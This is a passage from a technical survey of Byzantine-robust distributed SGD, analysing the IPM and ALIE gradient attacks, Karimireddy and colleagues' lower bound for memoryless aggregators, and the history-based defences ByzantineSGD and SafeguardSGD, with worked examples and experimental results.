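and the right-hand side is positive only while the gradient is longer than r. In the earlier example with seven workers, the true gradient was 1 and the theorem about Krum allowed an error of about 2.2, so an aggregate of −1.2 would have been within the bound. Near a minimum, the gradient always becomes this short eventually.

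Xie and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition of tolerance for distributed synchronous SGD. An aggregation rule F is tolerant if, whatever the Byzantine workers send,

⟨g, E[F(v₁, …, vₙ)]⟩ ≥ 0

They did not dispute the earlier theorems, only the idea that a bounded distance is enough to protect training.

Blanchard and colleagues had already required a positive inner product, but their guarantee for Krum does not cover gradients shorter than ησ, and η is about 59 with 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine. The new definition covers these shorter gradients too. However, it accepts an inner product of zero, so a rule that always returned the zero vector would count as tolerant, even though the model would never learn.

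### The theorem about the median

For the coordinate-wise median, Xie and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the honest workers outnumber the Byzantine ones by one. They state that the attacker can make the inner product negative if, in every coordinate,

|gⱼ| < σⱼ/√(n − f − 1)

With 13 honest workers, the limit is about 0.29σⱼ.

Suppose that gⱼ is positive and all f Byzantine workers send values below the smallest honest one. The sorted list then starts with f false values, so the median, in position f + 1, is the smallest honest value, however far below it the false values lie. The attack succeeds if the smallest honest value is negative on average, and Xie and colleagues use a statistical inequality to bound its expected value above by gⱼ − σⱼ/√(n − f − 1).

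"Fall of Empires" gives an example in which three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. The median could not have turned negative with the honest values 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 from the earlier example, because it can't go below the smallest of them. The attacker needs at least one honest worker whose gradient already has the wrong sign because of noise.

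If the noise is normal, the attack works against gradients almost six times as large as the theorem's limit, because the smallest of 13 normal values is on average 1.67σⱼ below the mean.

For some other kinds of noise, however, the theorem is false. Suppose each honest value is 100 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10, which puts the limit at about 2.9, so the theorem's condition holds. But no honest value is negative, so the median isn't either. The attacker can stop training by keeping the median at zero in practically every round, but cannot reverse it. The mistake is in the inequality, which holds for the spread within a single sample of honest values but not always for the standard deviation of the distribution they come from. The error matters little when the noise is roughly symmetric.

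### The theorem about Krum

Krum discards distant vectors, so the attacker has to stay close. Xie and colleagues again take the largest number of Byzantine workers that the rule allows, which for Krum means n = 2f + 3. All of them send −εv̄. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every honest vector lies within a distance ‖v̄‖ of the honest average.
- Any two honest vectors are at least β apart, and ε is small enough that ε‖v̄‖ ≤ β.
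- The number of honest workers, n − f, is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The proof compares the Krum scores of false and honest vectors. A false vector has f − 1 identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. By the first condition, both are within (2 + ε)‖v̄‖, so the score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖v̄‖². Every neighbour of an honest vector, honest or false, is at least ε‖v̄‖ away, so an honest vector's score is at least (n − f − 2)ε²‖v̄‖². With enough workers, this exceeds the false vector's score, so Krum selects −εv̄.

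Xie and colleagues' example has six honest workers, whose values average 0.217, and three Byzantine workers, who all send −0.1. Each value has four neighbours:

| Value sent | Four nearest other values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (three workers) | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.02 | 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.02, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.02, 0.26, 0, 0.38 | 0.1060 |
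| 0.26 | 0.14, 0.38, 0.02, 0.5 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.26, 0.5, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.4320 |

Krum selects −0.1, even though the example meets none of the theorem's three conditions. One honest value is too far from the average, two others are only 0.02 apart, and the theorem requires 59 honest workers for this ε (about 0.46). Xie and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

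The requirement on the number of workers is especially severe for small ε:

| ε | Honest workers required | Honest workers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 884 | 14 |
| 0.5 | more than 52 | 14 |
| 1 | more than 20 | 14 |

At ε = 0.1, the smallest system the theorem covers has 885 honest workers and 882 Byzantine ones, so the theorem does not explain the experiments, which had 25 workers in total.

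A rougher calculation gives a better estimate if we assume, as in the estimates for ALIE, that the noise is independent across very many coordinates. With 14 honest and 11 Byzantine workers, each score is the sum of 12 squared distances. For a false vector, ten of these are zero and the other two are about σ² + (1 + ε)²‖v̄‖² each. An honest vector with 12 honest neighbours scores about 24σ². Krum therefore selects a false vector as long as (1 + ε)‖v̄‖ is below about 3.3σ. This limits the length of the honest average v̄ to 3σ for ε = 0.1, 1.7σ for ε = 1 and 0.3σ for ε = 10. The last limit is barely more than the length of 0.27σ that v̄ would have from noise alone if the true gradient were zero.

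### Tests on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using 25 workers with batches of 50 images, and averaged ten runs. They began the attack only after the model had made some progress. Twelve workers were Byzantine in the tests of the median and 11 in the tests of Krum, the maximum for each rule. The results take the form of training curves:

| Rule | ε | Result |
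|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | Fails |
| Median | 0.1 | Fails |
| Median | 0 | Stops making progress |
| Median | −10 | Withstands the attack |
| Krum | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | Fails |
| Krum | 10 | Withstands the attack |

The results for Krum fit the rough calculation. Xie and colleagues had expected the median to be vulnerable mainly to large ε, but found it more fragile than their theorem predicted. They suggest that small false vectors increase the variance of training, but sorting the values gives a simpler explanation. With 12 identical false values among 25, the median is the false value unless all 13 honest values lie on the same side of it. When noise dominates, honest values nearly always lie on both sides of zero, so at ε = 0 the median is zero in almost every coordinate. At ε = 0.1, it is usually −0.1v̄ⱼ, and the model moves backwards at a tenth of its normal speed. At ε = 10, the false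 value is outside the honest range in many coordinates, and the median there is the most extreme honest value on that side. At ε = −10, the false vectors point the same way as the honest average and do no harm.

The test at ε = 0 also shows the weakness in the proposed definition, because a median of zero satisfies it even though training makes no progress.

IPM is thus not always small or well hidden. Karimireddy and colleagues describe both 2019 attacks as small perturbations hidden within the variance of honest gradients. That description fits the version of IPM they tested, with ε = 0.1, but not a vector ten times as long as the honest average, which works against the median because the median does not account for length.

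Xie and colleagues also explain why earlier tests had missed the problem. Blanchard and colleagues had tried sending the opposite of the gradient, but scaled it up so much that Krum easily rejected it. Yin and colleagues had relabelled digits, which probably produced false gradients on both sides of the honest ones, whereas an effective attack on the median puts them all on one side.

In every round, Xie and colleagues picked a new random set of workers and replaced their correct gradients with false ones, so each worker was Byzantine in almost half of the rounds. This makes no difference to the median or Krum, but it limits comparison with later work. Karimireddy and colleagues keep the same 11 of 25 workers Byzantine throughout, so a defence that relies on workers' past behaviour could pass their test and fail the original one.

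### What happens to a plain average

If the server simply averages all the vectors, the n − f honest workers contribute v̄ each and the f Byzantine workers −εv̄ each. The result is

(1 − δ(1 + ε)) · v̄

which still points the right way unless ε is greater than (n − f)/f. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, derive this threshold and test values on either side of it. With 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, the threshold is about 1.27. An attack with ε = 0.1, which defeats Krum, would leave a plain average with 52 percent of its normal step. Training would be slower, and the operator could compensate by raising the learning rate.

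Li and colleagues used 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, which puts the threshold for ε at 3. They tested ε = 0.5, which leaves 62.5 percent of the step, and ε = 100, which reverses the step and makes it 24 times as long. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all workers have similar data and send one gradient per round. In the sign-flipping attack, each Byzantine worker reverses its own gradient.

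| Rule | No attack | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 | Sign flipping | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 57.6% | 10.0% |
| Median | 78.8% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 68.8% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 68.5% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median | 63.3% | 59.4% | 36.8% | 65.3% | 26.2% |
| Krum | 67.5% | 58.2% | 50.6% | 65.2% | 10.0% |

At ε = 0.5, averaging loses about one point and the median loses 34. A quarter of the workers can harm the median this much because their values are identical and close to zero. In a coordinate where noise dominates, about half of the honest values lie on each side of zero, so the five false values are often in the middle of the sorted list. The median then returns the false value, whereas an average would dilute it.

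At ε = 100, averaging does no better than guessing, while the median and trimmed mean reduce the damage but do not prevent it. Krum should never select a vector that long, so its drop to 50.6 percent is hard to attribute to the attack. The drop may be due to unstable training, since Krum uses only one worker's gradient in each round.

An attacker who does not know the server's rule will therefore find it hard to choose ε. A small ε works against both the median and Krum but barely affects an average. A large ε ruins an average and harms the median, but Krum rejects the malicious updates.

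### How IPM differs from ALIE

| | ALIE | IPM |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | The Byzantine workers' own correct gradients are enough | The honest average |
| Direction of the bias | Nearly the same in every round, whatever the gradient | Opposite to the honest average |
| Size of the bias | A multiple of the honest standard deviation | A multiple of the honest average |
| Effect on a plain average | Shifts it by δzσⱼ in each coordinate | Shortens the step, or reverses it if ε is greater than (n − f)/f |

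Later experiments often ignore the difference in what the two attackers know. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) calculates ALIE's mean and standard deviation from the honest gradients, and Özfatura and colleagues assume that both attackers know everything.

Li and colleagues' sign-flipping results suggest how much an IPM attacker gains from its extra knowledge of the other workers. Sign flipping needs no such knowledge, but its false vectors differ because each carries its own worker's noise. IPM at ε = 0.5 left the median with 44.4 percent accuracy, compared with 68.8 percent under sign flipping, even though the flipped gradients were much longer. Sign flipping did more damage against a plain average, because only the total size of the false vectors matters there.

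Noise also affects the two attacks differently. ALIE's shift shrinks when honest workers agree, and in Li and colleagues' tests on MNIST it did not harm the median. IPM at ε = 0.5 lowered the median's accuracy in those tests from 96.1 to 90.7 percent and the geometric median's from 96.0 to 77.1. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 when each worker took 50 training steps before reporting, which they think reduces the variance between workers. ALIE then lowered the median's accuracy by about four points, and IPM lowered it by 14. ALIE is far more destructive when single gradients are noisy, as in the table above.

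Özfatura and colleagues argue that IPM depends heavily on the proportion of Byzantine workers. Karimireddy and colleagues evidently agreed, since they strengthened IPM by using 11 Byzantine workers, compared with five for their other attacks. But how much the proportion matters depends on the aggregation rule. In Li and colleagues' tests with 50 local steps, a single IPM worker out of 20 reduced Krum's accuracy by 10 percent. A single false vector has no copies to lower its Krum score, but it contains little random noise because it is computed from an average of honest vectors. This can help it get selected by Krum, as it does for ALIE's vector.

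Özfatura and colleagues think that a defence based on angles should detect IPM easily, because its vectors point exactly away from the honest average. ALIE would be less conspicuous, since they describe its shift as often perpendicular to that average. Li and colleagues' results only partly support this view. They tested a rule that divides the vectors into two groups by angle and averages the larger group. At ε = 100 its accuracy fell to 10 percent, so it must have included the false vectors in its average at least once in 6,000 rounds. Because angles do not depend on length, the rule could make the same mistake at ε = 0.5, where it would do little damage. When Li and colleagues shortened all unusually long vectors before grouping them, accuracy at ε = 100 rose to 81.3 percent.

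ALIE does not push directly against the gradient, so it relies more on repeating a similar shift from round to round. In training on CIFAR-10, Özfatura and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between its shifts in consecutive rounds averaged 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed the sign of the shift in every other round, the false vectors stayed just as far from the honest average, but the model trained normally under a trimmed mean, a defence that ordinary ALIE defeats.

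## Why a filter without memory cannot remove a steady bias

ALIE failed in Özfatura and colleagues' test when its signs alternated, so its damage comes from repetition, which a per-round filter cannot detect. In December 2020, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every per-round filter has this weakness.

### How a small bias overtakes the noise

Suppose that after filtering, a bias of length b remains in the server's update and points the same way in every round. Over T rounds it adds up to bT. An honest worker's noise points in a new random direction each time, so most of it cancels and its sum grows only to about σ√T. For b = 0.1σ, the two sums compare as follows:

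| Rounds | Sum of the bias | Typical sum of one worker's noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 10σ |
| 10,000 | 1,000σ | 100σ |

A steady bias of b per round adds up to as much as the accumulated noise after (σ/b)² rounds, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one round. In Baruch and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean let through a shift of roughly 0.45σⱼ in each coordinate j, which exceeds one worker's accumulated noise after about five rounds. A bias of size b that changes sign every round never adds up to more than b.

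In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) observed this growth while training ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. The server added up each worker's gradients and measured how far each sum lay from a typical one. The Byzantine workers behaved honestly for half a pass through the data, then sent ALIE's vectors. An honest worker's distance grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, while a Byzantine worker's grew linearly once the attack started.

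Their main tests used a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations. This held the coordinate-wise median to 21.4 percent accuracy and the geometric median to 22.0 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for SGD on the honest workers alone. Krum reached 22.4 percent even with one fewer Byzantine worker.

The arithmetic assumes that the direction of the bias stays fixed. Özfatura and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.94 between consecutive shifts over 6,250 rounds, which supports this assumption but does not establish it. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, and a direction that turned that much every round could end up pointing anywhere over a long run. ALIE's formula rules this out because the shift in each coordinate keeps its sign, so shifts from different rounds cannot cancel. Part of the 20 degrees probably comes from re-estimating σⱼ each round from a small number of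 workers.

When honest workers sent momentum, a running average of their own gradients, the cosine increased to 0.995 with 90 percent of the weight on the past and to 0.999 with 99 percent. Consecutive running averages share most of their content, so their estimated spread hardly changes from one round to the next.

### Where the model settles

On most losses the drift does not go on for ever. As the model moves away from the optimum, the true gradient grows and pushes it back. The simplest example is the loss μx²/2 with a single parameter x, where μ is the curvature. The gradient is μx, so with a bias of b in every update the model moves according to

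xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ(μxₜ + b)

The model stops where μx + b = 0, at a distance of b/μ from the optimum, and the loss there exceeds its minimum by b²/(2μ). The distance to this point is multiplied by 1 − γμ in each round, so the model covers 63 percent of the way in about 1/(γμ) rounds. The next table uses b = 0.1 and γ = 0.01.

| Curvature μ | Final distance from the optimum | Final excess loss | Rounds to cover 63 percent |
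|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0 | No limit | None | Never settles |

The model drifts without limit only where the loss is flat, and drift there changes the parameters without raising the loss. Nearly flat directions are more dangerous, because the gradient is too weak to stop the drift until the model has moved a long way.

Lowering the learning rate γ does not reduce the error from a steady bias, because the point where x comes to rest does not depend on γ. It does reduce the effect of random noise. If the update also contains noise with standard deviation σ, x fluctuates around its resting point by about σ√(γ/(2μ)), so dividing γ by 100 makes the fluctuations ten times smaller. This is why engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The effect of an alternating bias also shrinks with γ. Such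 a bias makes x swing back and forth by about γb/2, which is 0.0005 for the values in the first row of the table, so ordinary training tolerates alternating errors well.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, prove a bound for much more general losses, including those with many valleys. Let Δ be the excess loss at the start, L an upper limit on the curvature, and V² the variance of the server's update. If γ is at most 1/L, then

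average of ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² over T rounds ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + γLV² + b²

where ∇f(xₜ) is the true gradient in round t, b is the length of the bias, and all the quantities are expected values. Longer training with a smaller learning rate makes the first two terms as small as one likes, but leaves b². No one can remove that last term by a better proof, since in the example the gradient at the resting point is exactly −b. Dorfman and colleagues put the bias that Byzantine workers can inject in each round at the order of σ√δ.

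### Which algorithms the theorem covers

Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem concerns permutation-invariant algorithms. Suppose a table holds all the gradients from a training run, with a row for each round and a column for each worker. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if it produces the same model however the entries within each row are shuffled, even if every row is shuffled differently. Shuffling destroys the link between what a worker sent in one round and what it sent in the next, so a permutation-invariant algorithm doesn't use that link.

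The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan belong to this class. So does DnC, apart from its random choice of coordinates, which does not depend on the workers' identities. DnC resists ALIE, but the theorem allows for attackers whose false vectors do not stand out along one direction.

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, every memoryless method is permutation-invariant, but there are trivial exceptions. A server that always used worker 7's gradient would have no memory, yet shuffling the gradients among workers would change its result. If worker 7 were Byzantine, the attacker would control that server's updates.

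An algorithm can also have a memory and still be permutation-invariant. Many engineers apply momentum on the server, which combines the workers' vectors with a rule F and then takes a running average of the results:

uₜ = β · uₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

Here β is the weight on the past. Shuffling the workers in any round leaves F, and therefore uₜ, unchanged. With β = 0.9, the running average reduces independent noise in F to about 23 percent of its original standard deviation. A steady bias in F passes through at full strength, because the weights add up to one. The same holds for any other processing the server does after filtering, such as adjusting the learning rate or averaging the models from several rounds.

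Centred clipping, the aggregation rule that Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in the same paper, compares each vector with the previous round's aggregate. This is a form of memory too, but it doesn't track individual workers. On its own, centred clipping lost significant accuracy under the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10, as the older rules did. For the theorem not to apply, an algorithm has to link gradients from the same worker, either in the server's records or in a running average that the worker keeps.

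### Two problems that give the server the same data

The theorem states that for any permutation-invariant algorithm there is a training problem on which its expected excess loss after t rounds is at least of the order of

δσ²/μ

provided that the number of Byzantine workers, δn, is at least 4(1 + ln t). Karimireddy and colleagues prove this by constructing two problems with different optima in which the server receives the same vectors.

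In the first problem, all n workers are honest. The loss is μx²/2 − σ√p · x, where p is a small probability, and its minimum is at x = σ√p/μ. Each worker's gradient is

- μx − σ/√p with probability p,
- μx otherwise.

These average to the true gradient, μx − σ√p, with a variance just below σ². Most workers therefore send the same slightly high value, and a few send a much lower one that corrects the average.

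In the second problem, the loss is μx²/2, and its minimum is at zero. Honest workers have no noise and always send μx. In each round, the Byzantine workers draw a random number C from the same distribution as the number of low values in the first problem. C of them send the low value μx − σ/√p, and the rest send μx.

With 300 workers, σ = μ = 1 and p = 1/30, the server in both problems receives about ten values per round that lie 5.5 below the rest. In the first problem every worker is honest, so the low values are genuine and the optimum is at 0.18. In the second, 60 workers are Byzantine and the low values are false, so the optimum is at zero. The median ignores the low values and takes the model to zero, which is wrong in the first problem. The plain average takes it to 0.18, which is wrong in the second, and any point in between is wrong in both. A server that kept records of individual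 workers could tell the problems apart, because every worker occasionally sends a low value in the first and only the 60 Byzantine workers do in the second.

The Byzantine workers can imitate a round of the first problem only if at most δn workers send the low value in that round. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set p to δ/6, so that the expected number of low values is a sixth of the number of Byzantine workers. A standard inequality for sums of independent random variables then shows that, under the theorem's condition, the number of low values stays within δn in all t rounds with probability at least one half.

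The two optima are σ√p/μ apart. Wherever the model ends up, its excess losses in the two problems therefore add up to at least μ/4 times the square of that distance, or σ²p/(4μ). The server receives the same data in both problems at least half the time, so the two expected excess losses add up to at least σ²p/(8μ). The larger of them is at least half of that, σ²p/(16μ), which for p = δ/6 is δσ²/(96μ).

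The printed proof has several mistakes in its symbols, including a reversed inequality, and it drops constants in the last step to get δσ²/(6μ). These mistakes do not affect the theorem because it gives only the order of the error.

### An error floor, not divergence

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for a loss with a given curvature, the error of a method without history has a lower bound that stays the same however long training lasts. This is weaker than their claim, made in several places, that such methods diverge. The bound agrees with the quadratic example, where a bias of σ√δ gives an excess loss of δσ²/(2μ). It becomes arbitrarily large only for losses with less and less curvature. The remaining error can still ruin a model, as it evidently did in Baruch and colleagues' experiments, but the model settles at a bad point rather than diverging.

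The theorem also describes a worst case, in which the honest gradients are very unusual, with rare errors of size σ/√p that all lie on one side. For the median and similar rules, the harm comes from the first problem, which involves no attack. A firm limit on the noise lowers the floor but does not eliminate the bias. Suppose that no honest gradient can lie further than V from the true one. The low values can then be at most about V below the rest, which moves the optimum by pV/μ, and the same argument gives a floor of order δ²V²/μ. Dorfman and colleagues describe a rule whose squared error in a single round is of order δ²V², apart from logarithmic factors and the ordinary sampling error.

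The condition on the number of workers is severe. For 10,000 rounds it requires about 41 Byzantine workers, which means a system of at least 205 workers if a fifth are Byzantine. The experiments were much smaller:

| Experiment | Byzantine workers | Rounds that the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues, ALIE | 5 of 25 | 1 |
| Karimireddy and colleagues, IPM | 11 of 25 | 5 |
| Baruch and colleagues, MNIST | 12 of 51 | 7 |

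The inequality in the proof is much looser than necessary. A direct calculation for 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, shows that over 10,000 rounds the imitation still succeeds half the time if p is 0.029, slightly below the theorem's value of 0.033. The floor is then about 12 percent lower than the formula gives.

Karimireddy and colleagues write that a method without history keeps an error "even after infinite time". A more basic difficulty is that, with a fixed number of workers, their condition eventually fails. Sooner or later, more than δn workers in the first problem will send the low value at once, and a count of these values would show that at least one was honest.

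Adding noise to both problems closes this gap, and an example with two honest workers and one Byzantine worker is enough to show it. Every gradient is either μx or the lower value μx − 1. In problem A, honest workers send the lower value with probability 1/4, so the optimum is at 1/(4μ). In problem B, the probability is 1/2 and the optimum is at 1/(2μ).

In problem B the Byzantine worker never sends the low value. In problem A it waits to see the honest values. If neither is low, it sends the low value with a probability of 5/9. If one is low, it does so with a probability of 1/2, and if both are low, it does not. The probabilities for the number of low values are:

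| Low values in a round | A, honest workers only | A, all three workers | B, all three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| 1 | 6/16 | 8/16 | 8/16 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |

The last two columns are identical. A permutation-invariant algorithm can use only the number of low values in each round, so it cannot distinguish the two problems, however many rounds it runs. In one of them, its expected excess loss is at least 1/(128μ). The claim about infinite time is therefore correct, even though the published proof does not establish it.

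A server that keeps a record of each worker's values can easily identify the honest workers. In problem A, the honest workers send the low value in a quarter of the rounds and the Byzantine worker sends it in half. In problem B, the honest workers send it in half of the rounds and the Byzantine worker never does. Since two of the three workers are honest, the server only has to find the two whose frequencies agree. After a few hundred rounds, it could reliably tell a frequency of 1/4 from one of 1/2.

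### Why Byzantine identities have to stay fixed

This solution fails if the attacker can take over a different worker in each round. Suppose the attacker chooses the worker at random each time. In problem A, each worker then sends the low value with probability (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2)/3 = 1/3. In problem B, the probability is (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3, which is also 1/3. The workers' records are now the same in both problems, and so is any statistic the server could compute from them.

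The argument applies to any number of workers. If the attacker chooses the Byzantine set at random in every round, this shuffles the rows of the table, and an algorithm gains nothing by using workers' identities. Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound then covers all algorithms, so they assume a fixed Byzantine set.

Per-round filters tolerate changes in which workers are Byzantine. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that this could make the filters' guarantee seem stronger, but ALIE showed that this guarantee permits a great deal of damage. A defence that assumes a fixed Byzantine set can obtain a model that approaches the optimum. Dorfman and colleagues prove that a suitable method can also tolerate a limited number of changes to the set during a run.

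### Larger batches

Larger batches also lower the floor, and they don't require the server to keep any records. In the theorem, σ is the noise in the vector a worker sends. If each worker averages the gradients of B examples instead of one, the variance falls from σ² to σ²/B and the floor falls to the order of δσ²/(Bμ). ALIE's shift shrinks as well. To make the excess loss 100 times smaller, every worker needs a batch 100 times as large.

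A batch acts as a short memory because the worker combines many of its own gradients before it sends anything. The server can then shuffle the workers without separating those gradients. The set of Byzantine workers can also change between rounds, as long as each honest worker stays honest until it finishes its batch.

Dorfman and colleagues consider this remedy extremely inefficient. By their estimate, T rounds of training require batches of order T, or T² gradients per worker in total. For T = 10,000, that is 100 million gradients instead of 10,000. The estimate fits their bound for convex losses, which contains b rather than b².

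Their comparison keeps the number of rounds fixed, though. If the total number of gradients per worker, C, is fixed instead, their bound for non-convex losses gives a milder result. With about √C rounds and batches of about √C examples, all three terms of the bound are of order 1/√C, the same as for ordinary SGD without attackers. For convex losses, their bound gives an error of order 1/C^(1/3) at best, compared with 1/√C for SGD. The amount of extra computation therefore depends on the loss, but the model receives far fewer updates in either case.

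The number of updates matters when training neural networks. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested the trade-off between larger batches and more updates by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers. Every run made 160 passes through the 50,000 training images, so larger batches meant fewer updates. The table gives the accuracy of the geometric median under ALIE, using the best learning rate for each entry.

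| Batch per worker | Updates (approximate) | No attack | 1 Byzantine worker | 3 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31,000 | 92.0% | 83.8% | 63.1% |
| 64 | 16,000 | 91.5% | 87.9% | 70.9% |
| 128 | 7,800 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| 256 | 3,900 | 89.3% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 512 | 2,000 | 88.2% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% |

The best batch size rose from 32 without an attack to 128 with one Byzantine worker and 256 with three. The coordinate-wise median gained even more from larger batches. With three Byzantine workers, its accuracy rose from 33.1 percent at a batch size of 32 to 83.3 percent at 512. Yang and colleagues also showed theoretically that, for a fixed amount of computation, the batch size that minimises their error bound grows with the Byzantine fraction and with σ.

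All of these runs used worker momentum with β = 0.9, so they do not isolate the effect of batch size on a method without memory. They do show that momentum at that setting was not enough with small batches and three Byzantine workers. Protection comes with a loss of about four points of accuracy, from 92.0 percent in an undisturbed run to 87.6 percent under attack. Large batches save time, however. With centred clipping and no attack, training took 2,007 seconds at a batch size of 32 and 309 seconds at 1,024.

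Yang and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by dividing the server's aggregate by its own length, so that only the learning rate determines the step size. This raised the geometric median's best result against three Byzantine workers from 87.6 to 89.1 percent. Under IPM, however, Krum stayed at 10 percent for every batch size, with or without the change. Three Byzantine workers out of eight is one more than Krum's guarantee allows at any batch size.

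Dorfman and colleagues found a way to get most of the benefit of a very large batch while computing far fewer gradients on average. The server draws the batch size at random in each round, so that small batches are common and very large ones rare. It applies its filter to a single gradient from each worker, then adds a weighted correction based on the difference between the filtered results for two larger batches. The weights are chosen so that, on average, everything cancels except the filtered result for the largest batch, which has roughly T examples. The remaining bias is therefore as small as if every round had used that batch, but for T = 10,000 a worker computes only about 21 gradients per round on average. This method has no memory from one round to the next, but it does not contradict the lower bound, because the occasional large batches give the server vectors with much less noise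 than the theorem assumes.

All of these methods need workers with enough data. A phone that holds 200 examples cannot usefully compute a batch of 10,000, and even a gradient over all 200 differs from the true one by about a fourteenth of the noise in a single example's gradient. Yin and colleagues' error term of δ/√b, for workers with b examples each, describes this limit. Larger batches also do not reduce heterogeneity, since honest workers with different kinds of data would compute different gradients even without noise.

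## Adding up each worker's past gradients, 2018 to 2026

The server can average a worker's gradients over many rounds without requiring larger batches. It keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients and compares the sums, so Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound does not apply. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) described the first such algorithm covered here, about a year before ALIE and IPM appeared.

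### ByzantineSGD and its three checks

Their algorithm, ByzantineSGD, is for convex losses, which have no valleys apart from the lowest one. It assumes that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance V of the true gradient, and it keeps the model within a distance D of its starting point x₁. Let vᵢ(t) be the gradient that worker i sends in round t. By round k, the server has two records for each worker:

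Sᵢ = vᵢ(1) + vᵢ(2) + … + vᵢ(k)

Pᵢ = ⟨vᵢ(2), x₂ − x₁⟩ + … + ⟨vᵢ(k), xₖ − x₁⟩

The server permanently removes a worker that fails any of three checks:

- Sᵢ must be within 4V√(TC) of a typical worker's sum.
- Pᵢ must be within 4DV√(TC) of the median of all the workers' values.
- The latest gradient must be within 4V of a typical gradient.

Here T is the planned number of rounds, p is the probability of failure that the operator accepts, and C is log(16nT/p). A worker's vector is "typical" if more than half of the workers' vectors are close to it.

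The check on Sᵢ limits the size of a steady bias. With 50 workers, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, the threshold is about 1,800V, so a worker could maintain a bias of about 0.18V per round for the whole run. With a million rounds, the limit falls to 0.02V per round.

An attacker could get around this check with errors that add up to zero. For example, it could push the model further right when the model was right of the optimum, and further left when it was left of it. Pᵢ exposes this because it records how a worker's gradients vary with the model's position. The server doesn't know where the optimum is, so it measures position from the starting point. This works just as well because the distance between the two points is fixed and the check on Sᵢ covers the difference.

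The server does not restart training when it removes a worker, since the thresholds have already limited that worker's influence. Alistarh and colleagues proved that, leaving out logarithmic factors, the average of the models from all T rounds has an excess loss of at most the order of

LD²/T + DV/√(nT) + δDV/√T

where L is an upper limit on the curvature. The first two terms are the error of ordinary SGD with n honest workers. The third is the cost of the attack, and they also proved that no algorithm can avoid it. All three terms shrink towards zero as training continues, so the error has no floor. Each worker computes only one gradient per round. However, once n exceeds about 1/δ², or 25 workers if a fifth are Byzantine, extra workers hardly reduce the error.

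Allen-Zhu and colleagues, including all three designers of ByzantineSGD, later found a simple way to defeat it on neural networks. Its thresholds apply to the whole run, so an attacker can behave honestly most of the time and use its entire allowed deviation in a short burst. In their attack, four of ten workers multiplied their gradients by −5 during five passes through the data. The average of all ten gradients was then (6 − 20)/10 = −1.4 times the true gradient, so the model moved backwards faster than it would normally move forwards.

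The server did not catch the attackers. Early in training, they made the network's parameters overflow within one pass. Late in training, when the learning rate was much lower, accuracy fell to 11 percent within two passes and never recovered above 40 percent. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses.

### SafeguardSGD: two windows of summed gradients

Allen-Zhu and colleagues then designed SafeguardSGD for neural networks and other losses with many valleys. It restarts the sums at fixed intervals, so an attacker cannot save up an allowance over the whole run. Each round has four steps:

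1. Every worker still in use sends its gradient. The server divides the gradient by the number of workers in use and adds it to two sums for that worker. The short sum restarts every T₀ rounds and the long sum every T₁ rounds.
2. For each window, the server looks for a worker whose sum is within a threshold θ of the sums of more than half of all the workers. This sum serves as a surrogate median. Each window has its own θ.
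3. The server removes any worker whose short or long sum is more than 2θ from the surrogate median for that window. The removal takes effect in the next round.
4. The server moves the model using the average gradient of the workers that were in use when the round began. The theoretical version also adds a little random noise.

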